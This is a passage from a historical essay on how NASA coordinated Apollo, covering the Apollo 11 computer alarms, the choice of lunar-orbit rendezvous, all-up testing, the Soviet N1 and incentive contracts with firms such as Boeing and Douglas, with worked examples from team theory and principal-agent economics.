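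Even so, NASA stopped using the network at about the time of the first Saturn V flight in 1967. The network needed a large staff and special computer programs, and it had failed to reveal a parts problem on a test version of the first stage. Richard Smith, who later ran the Saturn V office, said that tens of thousands of events per stage were hard to analyse, that the results usually arrived late, and that people could manipulate the figures to hide real problems. So what the technicians knew did not always reach the managers, even with a system designed to collect it.

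George Mueller, the head of human spaceflight, tried to solve this problem by making it easier for people to talk. He thought the field centres were too independent and did not communicate with headquarters regularly enough. In 1963 he set up five matching offices in Washington and at each centre, for programme control, systems engineering, testing, reliability and flight operations. Staff called them "GEM boxes", after Mueller's initials. A test manager in Huntsville could now discuss problems every day with a counterpart in Washington and settle many of them informally. Formal orders still came through the centre's director.

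Arthur Rudolph, who ran the Saturn V office until 1968, wanted a person's name on every chart. His staff kept notebooks listing who was responsible for each major system at Marshall, the other centres and the contractors, so that someone with a question about a faulty valve would know whom to phone. Von Braun required weekly notes of no more than a page from his laboratory chiefs and managers, according to American Spacecraft's *Managing Saturn*. He wrote questions and jokes in the margins and sent the notes back.

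Von Braun's laboratories lost their leading position in the reorganisations of 1962 and 1963. They had largely run the rocket team since its years in Germany, but now had to support the managers who oversaw contractors. A colleague recalled that von Braun found the first reorganisation painful to make. He explained it to his division heads in a three-page memorandum, remarking that such a paper had not been needed in the past.

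### The valve that nobody mentioned

Despite these precautions, a late change could escape notice. In January 1968 NASA flew the lander for the first time, without a crew, in Earth orbit. Shortly before the flight, engineers suspected that a fuel valve was leaking and decided to keep fuel out of the pipe leading to it until ignition. The fuel then had further to travel, so the engine was slow to start. A safety routine in the lander's computer detected too little thrust and shut the engine down.

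Don Eyles, one of the MIT programmers who wrote the lander's software, writes in *Tales from the Lunar Module Guidance Computer* (2004) that he and his colleagues could easily have made the routine wait longer, but nobody had told them about the valve. The public heard only that there had been a computer error. Controllers on the ground took over and achieved the flight's main objectives.

### The Apollo 11 alarms

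A more dangerous mismatch remained until the first landing. The lander carried a rendezvous radar for finding the main spacecraft after take-off from the Moon. According to Eyles, the crew had it on during the descent so that it would be warm if they had to abort. They had set its switch so that they, not the computer, controlled the antenna, which should have been harmless.

Sensors on the antenna converted its two angles into electrical signals using an 800-hertz alternating voltage. With the switch in this position, that voltage came from electronics supplied by Grumman. The guidance system interpreted the signals by comparing them with its own 800-hertz voltage. Years earlier, engineers had written an interface control document that required the two voltages to be "frequency locked" but not "phase synchronized". The voltages therefore had the same frequency but could peak at different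 moments. The offset depended on when the computer sent its first timing signal after it was turned on.

On Apollo 11 the offset happened to be close to the worst possible value. The signals no longer corresponded to any real angle, and the guidance electronics kept trying to correct for movements that were not happening. They sent the computer up to 6,400 corrections a second for each angle, and each correction took 11.72 millionths of a second to process:

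2 × 6,400 × 0.00001172 ≈ 0.15 seconds of computing time lost in every second

*Exegesis of the 1201 and 1202 Alarms* (1969), an MIT Instrumentation Laboratory memorandum that George Cherry sent to NASA two weeks after the landing, puts the loss of computing time at 15 per cent. Eyles uses 13 per cent, the figure the MIT engineers assumed at the time, which matched what they observed. The programmers had expected that something unknown might one day take up computing time, so they had insisted that the landing software tolerate a loss of about 10 per cent. Early in the descent the computer had more than 15 per cent of its time to spare. This fell to about 13 per cent when the landing radar began to supply data, and to 10 per cent or less when Buzz Aldrin called up an extra display to check the altitude.

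The computer then had more work than it could finish. It started a new round of navigation and steering calculations every two seconds, but the unfinished previous round still occupied some of its working memory. After several rounds it had no free memory for the next job, so it displayed an alarm and restarted itself. The alarm was numbered 1202 or 1201, depending on which kind of memory had run out.

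The lander kept flying because the programmers had prepared for restarts. About a year earlier, they had been asked to write software that let the computer go off and come back on in the middle of a landing. They made the software record waypoints as it worked, so that after a restart each vital job resumed from its latest waypoint. This was Hora's method applied to calculation, since an interruption destroyed only the work done since the last stable point. The restart also cleared unfinished rounds of steering and dropped jobs that the programmers had not marked as essential, including Aldrin's display. They had chosen the essential jobs months before the landing because, Cherry explains, they did not want the computer's scheduling program to cancel jobs on its own, in case it cancelled one that the landing needed.

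In Houston, a 26-year-old guidance officer, Steve Bales, had to say whether the landing could continue. He had taken part in a recent review that found alarm 1202 acceptable unless it came too often or the lander strayed from its path. Jack Garman of NASA and Russ Larson of MIT supported him, and he answered "go". But in the next phase of the descent, the essential software alone left less than 10 per cent of the computer's capacity to spare, so restarting the computer could not reduce the load enough. Three more alarms came within 40 seconds. They stopped when Neil Armstrong took over part of the steering, which reduced the computer's load. Armstrong said afterwards that dealing with the alarms had kept the crew from studying the landing site.

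Eyles attributes the overload to the two voltages being out of phase. People have often blamed the crew's checklist, and *Apollo 11 Program Alarms* (Adler, 1998) blames wrongly set radar switches. Eyles, who worked on the lander's software with Adler, once gave the same explanation but later rejected it, because the switch settings would have caused no trouble if the voltages had been in phase. His account is more convincing, since it also explains why a test crew had found the fault before the lander's first flight and documented it, though nobody corrected it.

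George Silver of MIT remembered those tests when he heard the alarms on television at home. He finally reached MIT's representatives in Houston less than an hour before the astronauts were due to leave the Moon. Cherry wrote in his memorandum that some people had known about the radar interface and many had known what a 15 per cent loss would do, but "these folks never got together on the subject". His team changed the software to ignore the radar when the switch was in the wrong position. He also proposed regular meetings where hardware and software engineers would ask one another "what if" questions.

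American Spacecraft's *Apollo Integration* attributes much of Apollo's success to solving this kind of problem thousands of times. A lieutenant colonel and an aerospace engineer could usually work out a solution together, but someone had to arrange for them to meet.

### Why sharing a goal is not enough

Everyone involved in the radar fault wanted Apollo 11 to land, and nobody had an obvious reason to conceal the fault. The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner began to develop a theory of such groups in the 1950s. Their team theory studies people who have the same utility function but different information. A small example shows how such people can still do badly.

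Suppose a hardware engineer can tell whether a radar is draining a computer, and a software engineer can tell whether the computer has little time to spare. Each condition has a 50 per cent chance of holding, independently of the other. If both hold and nobody acts, the failure costs 10. Either engineer can order a repair beforehand at a cost of 4, but they cannot talk to each other. The average costs are:

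- Neither ever orders a repair: 0.25 × 10 = 2.5
- Only the hardware engineer acts, whenever he sees a drain: 0.5 × 4 = 2
- Each acts whenever he sees his own warning sign: 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 4
- They talk, and order one repair only if both conditions hold: 0.25 × 4 = 1

Without talking, the lowest cost they can achieve is 2, and only if they have agreed in advance that one of them, either the hardware or the software engineer, will act. If each leaves the job to the other, the cost rises to 2.5, and if both do it, the cost is 4. Talking would reduce the cost from 2 to 1, so it is worth doing if the conversation itself costs less than 1. Apollo's managers had to make this kind of judgement about thousands of possible conversations, usually without knowing which ones would matter.

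Engineers who tried to make the parts fit also had to persuade others to accept their help. In 1962 General Electric's engineers tried to help NASA integrate the rocket and spacecraft, but American Spacecraft's *Command Modules and Program Changes* reports that few people at NASA understood their role. Boeing and Chrysler did not want the engineers making unannounced visits. These firms shared the goal of a landing, but they did not necessarily want a competitor inspecting their work.

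Coordination is hard even without such rivalry. In the example, each engineer has four possible rules for responding to what he sees, so there are only sixteen pairs of rules to compare. Suppose instead that each sees a new yes-or-no signal at each of five steps and chooses between two actions every time. A complete rule must cover 62 possible histories of signals, which gives each engineer 2⁶² rules and the pair 2¹²⁴, or about 2 × 10³⁷. A single planner who could see the full situation could avoid searching through them all by starting with the last step, finding the best action for each situation, and working backwards. The engineers cannot do this separately, because the best action for one depends on how the other will respond to signals that the first has not seen.

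Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that this difficulty is fundamental. In their model, several agents act over a limited number of steps and share one reward, but each sees only part of what is happening. Finding the best joint plan is complete for NEXP (nondeterministic exponential time), which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. Two agents are enough for this result, provided there are fewer steps than possible states of the world (*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, 2026).

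So no algorithm can solve every such problem in polynomial time, that is, in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Unlike many results about hard problems, this one doesn't depend on the unproved assumption that P and NP differ. Bernstein and colleagues think the worst cases most likely need doubly exponential time, which would make even small ones impractical to solve.

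The theorem is about finding the best plan in the worst case, whereas NASA only needed a good enough plan for its own case. Its engineers could also talk to one another, and if agents can freely share everything they see, the problem becomes an ordinary one for a single planner. The problem is also easier when it has a helpful structure, for example when neither agent's actions affect the other's part of the world. Apollo's engineers could never separate the parts that completely, but they could choose some of the structure themselves. They limited the connection between rocket and spacecraft to about 100 wires, which reduced how much the people on each side needed to know about the other.

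## Choosing between rival plans

NASA had to choose a route to the Moon before it could set the boundaries between the vehicles. It did not choose one until July 1962, more than a year after Kennedy's speech. The man who argued hardest for that route worked at a centre that wasn't building the rocket or the spacecraft.

### Three routes to the Moon

In direct ascent, a rocket called Nova, much larger than the Saturn V, would send one spacecraft straight to the Moon, and the whole spacecraft would land and fly home. In Earth orbit rendezvous, two Saturn Vs would launch separately, one carrying the spacecraft and the other a tanker to refuel it in Earth orbit. The whole spacecraft would still land on the Moon. In lunar orbit rendezvous, a single Saturn V would carry everything. Two astronauts would go down in a small lander while the third stayed in lunar orbit with the heat shield and the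 fuel for the journey home.

Leaving weight in orbit saves a great deal of propellant. Going down from lunar orbit and coming back up takes a total change in speed of about 3.9 kilometres a second, and suitable engines expelled their exhaust at about 3 kilometres a second. The rocket equation then gives:

Mass before ÷ mass after = e^(change in speed ÷ exhaust speed) = e^(3.9 ÷ 3) ≈ 3.7

Every kilogram that makes the round trip therefore needs about 2.7 kilograms of propellant, not counting the tanks that hold it. The capsule that brought Apollo's crews back to Earth weighed about 5,500 kilograms, so leaving it in orbit saved roughly 15,000 kilograms of propellant.

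*Chariots for Apollo*, a NASA history by Brooks, Grimwood and Swenson (1979), gives the estimates that headquarters reached in June 1962:

| Route | Rockets per landing | What lands | Cost | First landing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct ascent | One Nova | The whole spacecraft | $10.6 billion | 6–8 months later |
| Earth orbit rendezvous | Two Saturn Vs | The whole spacecraft | $10.6 billion | 6–8 months later |
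| Lunar orbit rendezvous | One Saturn V | A small lander | $9.2 billion | Earliest |

Other proposals were stranger. According to *Contending Modes*, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California wanted to land tankers and an empty return vehicle by remote control, so a crew could arrive later and fly home in the vehicle. Two engineers at Bell Aerosystems suggested sending an astronaut one way and supplying him by rocket until NASA worked out how to bring him back.

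### Houbolt's campaign

John Houbolt, an expert on aircraft structures at NASA's Langley Research Center in Virginia, had taught himself orbital mechanics. He did not invent lunar orbit rendezvous. *Enchanted Rendezvous* (Hansen, 1995) recounts that William Michael of Langley worked out the weight saving in early 1960. Michael first showed his figures to colleagues one morning, and later that same morning a team from the Vought company presented a complete plan of the same kind.

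In December 1960 Houbolt told NASA's leaders that the method would cut the weight leaving Earth to half or less. Max Faget, who was designing spacecraft in Robert Gilruth's group, which later became the Houston centre, objected, "His figures lie." Faget and others thought Houbolt had underestimated the weight of a second cabin with its own guidance and power. Many engineers also feared that a crew who missed the rendezvous would die in orbit round the Moon, whereas a crew who missed one near the Earth could come home. Houbolt thought the other routes were more dangerous and offered no chance of a rescue. With his route, NASA could send a second lander as a spare, and even a single lander could serve as a lifeboat if the main spacecraft failed.

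In 1961 Seamans, NASA's general manager, set up one committee after another to study the problem. William Fleming's committee looked only at direct ascent. Bruce Lundin's committee listened to Houbolt, but none of its six voting members put his route first. Donald Heaton's committee had instructions to study rendezvous in Earth orbit, and Heaton refused to discuss any other kind. He told Houbolt, who was a member, to write his own report if he felt so strongly.

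On 15 November 1961 Houbolt bypassed several layers of managers and sent Seamans a nine-page letter. In it he asked, "Do we want to go to the moon or not?" He complained that committees began with ground rules, such as a crew of three and a direct flight, and then worked out how large a rocket these required. He wanted them to start with a rocket that NASA could realistically build and look for a plan to suit it.

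Seamans promised to give the idea more attention and passed the letter to Brainerd Holmes, who had just taken over human spaceflight. Holmes disliked the way Houbolt had sent it, but George Low thought the argument was sound. Holmes gave the question to his new deputy for systems, Joseph Shea. When Shea visited Langley in January 1962, he expected Gilruth's engineers to oppose Houbolt but found them beginning to agree with him.

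Participants still disagreed decades later about how much Houbolt had mattered. Gilruth said his group had favoured lunar orbit rendezvous from the beginning and would have chosen it without him. Houbolt called this "baloney", and the documents support him. In September 1961 Gilruth had written to headquarters that rendezvous would make the mission less reliable and less safe. Seamans remembered the group showing nothing but disdain for the idea during 1961, and Low said Houbolt's letter had brought it back into consideration.

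But Gilruth's engineers had their own reason to change their minds. The astronauts would be lying on their backs on top of a large landing rocket, and the engineers could not find a way for them to see the ground. They considered a porch outside the spacecraft and a glass bubble on top of it, and Faget admitted the result was a mess. Houbolt's letter got his route compared fairly with its rivals, but the difficulty of landing the whole spacecraft probably did more to convince Houston.

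### How Huntsville came to agree

Holmes asked Shea to recommend a route and to use the work to bring Houston and Huntsville closer together. Shea held meetings at which each centre had to listen to the other's case. He also hired Vought to study the lander under headquarters' supervision, because he and Holmes thought a contract run by one of the centres would be less objective. *Chariots for Apollo* reports that Houston had set a target of 9,000 kilograms for the lander, while Vought, which had promoted lunar-orbit rendezvous from the start, estimated 13,600. Shea used the higher figure in his comparisons. Apollo 11's lander weighed about 15,000 kilograms, so Faget had been right to suspect that the weights were optimistic, but the route's advantage was large enough to hold even with a heavier lander.

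Wernher von Braun's centre in Huntsville had the most to lose from lunar orbit rendezvous. Earth orbit rendezvous needed twice as many of its rockets, and Huntsville would have helped to develop the tanker and the docking methods. On 16 April 1962 Gilruth took his senior staff and several astronauts to Huntsville to argue for lunar orbit rendezvous. The same day, Dryden, NASA's deputy head, told Congress that the agency was betting on Earth orbit rendezvous.

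In mid-May Shea told von Braun privately that lunar orbit rendezvous looked like the best choice. He acknowledged that Huntsville would lose work, and suggested that it could take on a lunar base and roving vehicles, since Houston would already be very busy. On 7 June von Braun's staff spent six hours presenting their studies to Shea, nearly all in favour of Earth orbit rendezvous. Von Braun then recommended lunar orbit rendezvous, reading from notes he had written during the meeting. His staff were dismayed. He usually settled technical questions by consensus with his laboratory chiefs, as American Spacecraft describes, but this time he overruled them.

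In the speech, which Hansen reprints, von Braun said that all the routes could work, and that Earth orbit rendezvous even seemed to allow a somewhat greater margin of performance. But it required two successful launches in a row, and if the second failed, the first would be wasted. Separating the landing from the return to Earth would also let two teams develop two simpler spacecraft at the same time, with fewer points where Houston and Huntsville had to coordinate. He thought switching to Nova would be the worst choice, because NASA would have to raise the roof of its rocket factory near New Orleans, and his managers estimated an average delay of 19 months. Above all, he wanted a decision by early July, because without one he thought the chance of a landing within the decade would quickly disappear.

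Von Braun's choice, which Hansen calls altruistic, could also benefit Huntsville. He paired his support with a "strong recommendation" that NASA also develop an unmanned cargo vehicle, which would have used more Saturn Vs. NASA never built it, though Huntsville later managed the lunar rover contract. Shea's offer probably made it easier for von Braun to accept a loss, but von Braun's technical arguments do not depend on that offer.

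The heads of the human spaceflight centres agreed unanimously on 22 June. *Chariots for Apollo* notes that Seamans had long preferred this plan but had refused to force it on them. Webb accepted their recommendation. Dryden, who was in hospital, had thought the plan too dangerous but approved it, partly because everyone else agreed. NASA announced the decision on 11 July.

### Wiesner's objection

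Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, did not accept NASA's choice of lunar orbit rendezvous. His panel of experts preferred direct ascent, in which a single Saturn V would send two men straight to the Moon. In early July, Wiesner and his assistant, Nicholas Golovin, found a table in NASA's papers showing that lunar orbit rendezvous was the route most likely to end in disaster. NASA's Joseph Shea said the table contained an error and the odds were about the same for all the routes. Golovin later found it surprising that NASA rated direct ascent as more dangerous than an obviously more complicated plan. Neither side could settle the matter with figures, because the answer depended on how reliably astronauts could dock two spacecraft, which nobody had yet done.

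NASA's estimates also changed during the argument. *Chariots for Apollo* reports that by the autumn NASA thought another route would take ten months longer and might cost $3 billion more, about twice the cost difference it had estimated in June. Work already under way may explain some of the increase, but by then NASA was also defending a decision it had made.

During Kennedy's visit to Huntsville in September, von Braun was explaining the route to him when Wiesner interrupted to say it was no good. Webb and Wiesner argued in front of reporters until Kennedy stopped them and said the matter was still under review. On 24 October, during the Cuban missile crisis, Webb wrote to Wiesner that NASA would award the contract for the lander unless Wiesner wanted to take his objection to the president. Wiesner dropped the objection, and NASA chose Grumman two weeks later.

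Lambright writes that the conflict went to Kennedy, who backed Webb. *Chariots for Apollo*, which gives more detail, suggests that Kennedy heard the quarrel but never had to rule formally, because Wiesner expected to lose. Either way, Webb won because he had the president's confidence and the support of a united agency. Webb had told Wiesner that he valued independent criticism, but that an agency with work to do could not submit its decisions to outsiders for approval.

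### Testing the Saturn V all at once

George Mueller replaced Holmes in September 1963, when NASA seemed to have only about one chance in ten of landing within the decade. Von Braun's team planned to test the Saturn V one stage at a time, first flying the bottom stage with dummy stages on top, then adding a working second stage, and then the third. Mueller had worked on Air Force missiles, which engineers had tested as complete vehicles. In early November he ordered that the first Saturn V fly with all its stages working and a real spacecraft on top, an approach called all-up testing.

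Huntsville's engineers thought Mueller's plan was reckless. They had learned from many explosions to change one thing at a time, so they could tell what had gone wrong. Arthur Rudolph, the Saturn V manager, once showed Mueller a model of the Saturn V beside a much smaller one of the Minuteman missile to argue that the two were hardly comparable, and Mueller replied, "So what?"

A simple calculation shows why Mueller's plan was attractive. Suppose each stage works nine times out of ten, and engineers repeat any flight that fails. The average number of rockets they need before a complete one flies successfully is:

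- One stage at a time: 1/0.9 + 1/0.9² + 1/0.9³ ≈ 3.7
- All at once: 1/0.9³ ≈ 1.4

All-up testing is the better plan in this model whatever the odds, because testing one stage at a time has to end with the same complete flight. Huntsville's argument depends on engineers learning from early flights and improving later ones, which the model leaves out. Mueller expected them to do most of this learning on the ground, by firing each stage on a test stand.

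Von Braun could not refute Mueller's argument and accepted the order, though several of his senior people remained unhappy. The first Saturn V flew on 9 November 1967 and worked almost perfectly. The second, in April 1968, shook violently, lost two of its second-stage engines and could not restart its third stage. Huntsville's caution was therefore reasonable, and the first flight might have gone worse. But von Braun later wrote that without all-up testing the landing could not have happened as early as 1969.

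### Sending Apollo 8 to the Moon

NASA had planned to test the lander with a crew in Earth orbit at the end of 1968, on the third Saturn V, but the lander would not be ready until early 1969. In the summer of 1968 George Low, who now managed the spacecraft in Houston, suggested flying without it and going to the Moon instead. This would keep the programme moving and give the crew and controllers practice in navigating there. American intelligence also believed that the Soviet Union might soon send men round the Moon.

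Low proposed the idea to Gilruth on the morning of 9 August, then to the heads of flight operations and the astronaut office. That afternoon they all flew to Huntsville to discuss it with von Braun, Samuel Phillips and the director of the launch centre. They agreed to look for anything that would rule it out and meet again in Washington five days later. There, Thomas Paine, Webb's deputy, reminded them that they had recently been unsure whether to put a crew on this rocket. He asked each person for an opinion, and all were in favour.

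The obvious objection was that without a lander the crew had only one main engine to bring them home from lunar orbit. Webb and Mueller heard of the plan at a conference in Vienna. Mueller was doubtful, and Webb was shocked. He had defended NASA before Congress after the fire, and knew how badly the deaths of three more astronauts would damage it. He eventually let the preparations go ahead, but NASA was not to commit publicly to a lunar flight until Apollo 7 had tested the spacecraft in Earth orbit.

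Apollo 7 flew well in October, a few days after Webb had left NASA. Paine, now acting head, gave the final approval in November, and Apollo 8 reached lunar orbit on 24 December. The flight was risky because it carried no lander in which the crew could survive if an oxygen tank burst, as one later did on Apollo 13.

### Where authority mattered

All these plans had rivals, and people who would have to carry them out could criticise them before someone with authority made the final decision. Those who lost the argument then worked on the plan they had opposed. Huntsville, for example, built a rocket for a route that gave it less work, and tested it in a way that many of its engineers disliked.

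The managers used authority differently each time. Low had very little power over the other centres, so he persuaded them one by one until Webb faced a united group of managers. Mueller gave an order. Holmes and Shea could have done the same in 1962, but they spent five months seeking agreement because they would need both centres' cooperation for years. They still used their authority to make the centres include in their comparison a plan that neither had invented, and to make them finish by a set date. A majority vote might not have settled the matter, because with three options, majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

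The critics were not always independent. By June 1962 Shea already favoured one of the plans he was judging. Lester Lees, who argued against lunar orbit rendezvous on Wiesner's panel, was a paid consultant to North American, which wanted its own spacecraft to land. Drexler's proposal to separate planners from critics in AI systems would face a similar problem if both had a stake in the same result.

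### The Soviet Moon programme

The Soviet state was far more centralised than the American one, but it had no equivalent of NASA to run its Moon programme. Powerful chief designers, each with his own bureau, competed for the support of ministers and Party leaders. Sergei Korolev wanted to land men on the Moon with a giant rocket called the N1. Vladimir Chelomei had a smaller rocket and a spacecraft to fly round the Moon, and he also proposed a giant rocket of his own.

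The Soviet leadership did not formally order a landing until August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy's speech. Even then it gave the landing to Korolev and the flight round the Moon to Chelomei, so the country was paying for two lunar programmes with different rockets. In 1965 it decided that the flight round the Moon would use a spacecraft from Korolev's bureau on Chelomei's rocket. But Chelomei kept promoting his alternative to the N1, Korolev's rocket for the landing, for several more years.

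Korolev also quarrelled with Valentin Glushko, the leading rocket engine designer, about which propellants to use. Nobody made them settle it, and Glushko refused to build the engines Korolev wanted. Korolev turned to Nikolai Kuznetsov, whose bureau made aircraft engines. Kuznetsov's rocket engines were fairly small, and the N1's first stage needed 30 of them.

In a letter of May 1961 that Hansen reprints, Houbolt warned about clusters of engines. If each engine works 96 per cent of the time, all eight engines of an early Saturn work together only 72 per cent of the time (0.96⁸). With 30 engines the figure falls to 29 per cent. The N1 could fly with a few engines shut down, so its chances were better than this. But it needed a control system to select which engines to stop, and on the first flight, in February 1969, that system shut down all of them.

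Like the Saturn V, the N1 flew with all its stages live from the first launch. But the Soviet Union had never built a stand for test-firing the complete first stage, so engineers had to discover its faults in flight. All four launches failed while the first stage was still firing. The second, on 3 July 1969, destroyed the launch pad.

Historians such as Asif Siddiqi regard the rivalry between designers as an important cause of the failure, but only one of several. The programme started late, had much less money than Apollo and was a low priority for the military, which controlled many of the resources. Korolev died in January 1966, and his successor, Vasily Mishin, had less influence. The designers' disputes made some of these problems worse by delaying the start and spreading a small budget over competing projects. A binding choice in 1961 would have saved time and money, but the leadership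 would still have had to put enough of both into testing the first stage on the ground.

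## How NASA got contractors to serve the plan, and how warnings were lost

Once NASA had chosen its route to the Moon, it relied on private companies to build almost everything for the journey. The companies wanted the landing to succeed, but they also wanted profits, future contracts and steady work for their engineers. At the White House meeting of November 1962, Webb gave Kennedy two examples of how these other aims could affect the budget.

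McDonnell Aircraft was building the Gemini spacecraft while its engineering work on the Phantom fighter jet was declining. James McDonnell, who ran the company, wanted to spend $25 million a month on Gemini, but Webb allowed him $16 million, according to the JFK Library transcript. Webb thought McDonnell hoped to keep his spare engineers busy and, if the spacecraft was ready early, sell some to the Air Force. Boeing had offered to put 7,000 people to work on the first stage of the Saturn V as soon as possible, but NASA planned for 3,900. Webb warned that accepting offers like these would raise NASA's budget from about $6 billion to $7 billion or more.

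Kennedy asked whether the companies had won their contracts by bidding. Webb said they had, but the bids were estimates, not fixed prices. A company made its proposal look as good as it could. After NASA selected it, the cost rose, partly because the company studied the work more carefully and partly because NASA added requirements. In some cases NASA was trying to refuse contractors any profit on the increase, though Webb thought they deserved a fee for work NASA had added.

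### The principal-agent problem

Economists call this a principal-agent problem. A principal asks an agent to do something on its behalf, and the two want different things. "Agent" here means someone who acts for another, as an estate agent does, which is narrower than its meaning in theories of agency in general. In Apollo, NASA was the principal and the contractor was the agent.

The principal's difficulty comes from hidden effort and hidden information. NASA could count the workers in a Boeing factory, but it could not easily tell how much effort Boeing's best managers were putting into the rocket rather than airliners. Boeing also knew better than NASA how many people the job needed. A unitary agent has neither problem, because it carries out its own plans.

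One way to encourage effort is to pay for results. Suppose the contractor's pay is

w = a + bx

where a is a fixed fee, x is a measured result, such as the money saved against a target, and b is the share of x that the contractor keeps. If b is zero, the contractor earns nothing by trying harder. If b is one, it keeps everything it saves, but a strike or a cracked tank could wipe out its profit, so it will demand a higher fixed fee to accept the risk.

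The best value of b balances effort against risk. In the standard model, the measured result is the contractor's effort e plus luck, which averages zero and has variance v. Effort costs the contractor ½ce², so each extra unit is harder than the last. Risk costs it ½rb²v, where r measures how much it dislikes risk. The contractor works harder until another unit of effort costs as much as it earns, which happens at e = b/c. The joint gain to NASA and the contractor is then the saving, minus the cost of effort, minus the cost of risk:

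b/c − b²/(2c) − ½rb²v

The fixed fee does not appear, because it only moves money from one party to the other. The joint gain is greatest when

b = 1 / (1 + rcv)

Suppose each unit of effort saves a million dollars on average, c and r are both 0.1, and luck typically moves the result by 10 million dollars either way, so v is 100. The best share is 1 / (1 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 100) = 0.5. In millions of dollars:

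| Contractor's share | Average saving | Cost of effort | Cost of risk | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Letting the contractor keep all of the saving doubles it, but effort and risk then offset the whole amount. If luck moved the result by 20 million dollars instead of 10, the best share to give the contractor would fall to 0.2. Bonuses should therefore be weaker for work whose results are harder to predict.

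The model has only one task, whereas a company building a rocket has many. Its engineers might, for example, spend their time either finishing a stage sooner or checking its welds. On a fixed fee, the company has no financial reason to neglect the welds. If NASA pays for every week saved but cannot measure the quality of the welds until the stage flies, each hour of checking costs the company part of a bonus. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom concluded in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) that when a principal cannot measure one task, it should reduce the bonus on other tasks that compete for the same attention, and sometimes pay no bonus at all, even for a task it can measure perfectly.

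### From fixed fees to incentives

Under most of its early development contracts, NASA reimbursed whatever the company spent and added a fixed fee that did not depend on how well the company did. In the model, this is a share of zero. Such a contract gave McDonnell no reason to send its spare engineers home, since NASA would pay their wages. Levine (1982) reports in *Managing NASA in the Apollo Era* that final costs under such contracts sometimes differed from predictions by more than 200 per cent.

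NASA began to replace them with incentive contracts, whose fees rose or fell with cost, delivery dates or technical performance. It issued one in fiscal year 1961 and 34 in 1964, and was managing about 200 by the middle of 1966. The field centres usually started a project on a fixed fee, while the engineers were still working out what to build. They added incentives as the requirements became firmer, and moved towards a fixed price when they could predict the cost. This order fits the formula because luck affects the result less as a design settles, and the contractor can then bear a larger share.

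The managers of human spaceflight decided to reward on-time delivery first, cost second and performance third. They expected a company that wanted its delivery bonus to insist on a clear specification, because without one NASA would have grounds to reject the hardware. Both sides would then have to agree early on what they were building. George Mueller also thought delay was a major cause of expense. According to *Chariots for Apollo*, he argued to Congress and the budget bureau that a slower programme would have to pay its workforce for longer.

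NASA hired the consultants Booz, Allen and Hamilton to find out whether the incentives worked. Their report of August 1966 covered 15 contracts worth 1.5 billion dollars, or 62 per cent of the value of NASA's incentive contracts when the study began. Companies on incentive contracts delivered on time and met their specifications more reliably than companies on fixed fees. As the model predicts, they also asked for higher fees for the added risk, for example 8 per cent instead of 7.

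But the consultants found little connection between the incentives and how motivated a company was. Companies were usually trying to win their next contract, and those working on human spaceflight knew that the public was watching. The better results may have come about because NASA had to define the work more clearly before it could write an incentive contract. Levine notes that the contracts did improve definition, though mostly as a by-product. The consultants also thought that any contract could do little to limit cost growth, because NASA kept changing what it wanted.

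### Bonuses for stages that had to wait

Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), examined NASA's incentive contracts with Boeing, which built the first stage of the Saturn V, and Douglas, which built the third. NASA offered the two companies about $26.2 million for early delivery, including $20.8 million for Boeing. To earn it, Boeing had to deliver its stages six weeks ahead of schedule, and Douglas generally had to deliver 30 days ahead. Delivery on the due date earned nothing extra. By delivering early, Boeing could raise its fee from about $25 million to the maximum of about $46 million without saving any money or exceeding its performance targets.

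However, a Saturn V could not fly without its second stage, which North American was building. In December 1965 a review team under Samuel Phillips reported that manufacturing of this stage was at least five months behind schedule. Headquarters still approved new contracts that paid Boeing and Douglas for speed, Boeing's in March 1966 and Douglas's in June, although their stages were not holding up the launch.

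Two other decisions made the bonuses harder to justify. In early 1965 NASA had postponed delivery of the later stages by up to seven months, partly to leave time for changes after the first flights. Before negotiating the postponement, NASA estimated that it would add 22 million dollars to the Boeing and Douglas contracts, and the companies estimated 33 million. Within a year, NASA was offering bonuses to bring the dates forward. NASA also began to fly Douglas's stages to Florida in a large cargo aircraft, the Super Guppy. The flight took about a day, while the contract had allowed four weeks for the journey by sea. The aircraft saved about as much time as the bonus was meant to gain, and it was already carrying stages when headquarters approved the contract.

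Boeing and Douglas earned about 11.5 million dollars of the bonuses, and NASA then put all the early stages into storage. Two of Boeing's stages, for which it earned about 6.4 million dollars, left for Florida 9 and 13 months after NASA accepted them. The fire of January 1967 delayed launches and nobody could have planned for it, so the storage is weaker evidence against NASA than it looks. The lateness of the second stage is better evidence, because NASA's own reviewers had reported it before headquarters approved the contracts.

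NASA disagreed with the audit. It said its schedules had slipped by 12 months between 1962 and 1964, but had then held steady for two years under the new schedule and the incentives. By late 1966 it was planning to launch some rockets up to two months early. NASA also said that North American had been catching up, and that relying on a cargo aircraft before it was proven would have been reckless. The point about the aircraft is reasonable. But the claim about catching up was based on a North American forecast that Huntsville itself called highly optimistic, and the first four second stages arrived six to eight months late.

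The steadier schedule is hard to attribute to the bonuses, because NASA introduced them along with more realistic dates and closer management, and gave all three as reasons for the improvement. The official dates were also steadier than the work itself. In December 1965, Mueller expected the first Saturn V flight to be three to nine months late.

Mueller changed the policy himself in July 1966. He told Huntsville to emphasise cost in the contracts for the next batch of stages, and to penalise late delivery but not reward early delivery. In October 1969 NASA and the Defense Department issued a joint guide based on more than 5,000 incentive contracts. They advised managers not to reward early delivery in most cases, because an early product was usually of no use to the government and could add to its costs.

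The second stage stayed on a fixed fee throughout. Phillips's team had advised NASA not to put it on an incentive contract until North American had the work under control. This was sensible according to the formula, because the results were so unpredictable. Boeing's and Douglas's work was more predictable and suited a stronger bonus. NASA could therefore defend each of the three contracts separately, but together they encouraged speed everywhere except on the second stage, where NASA needed it. The formula assumes that the value of one contractor's result doesn't depend on what the others do, which isn't true of a rocket.

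Huntsville might have prevented some of this. It first proposed paying Boeing and Douglas their full delivery bonus for delivering on time, but Mueller told it to reward early delivery instead. GAO found in Huntsville's records that several officials had doubts about emphasizing delivery dates so heavily, but found no sign that anyone had told headquarters.

### Surveyor and Lunar Orbiter

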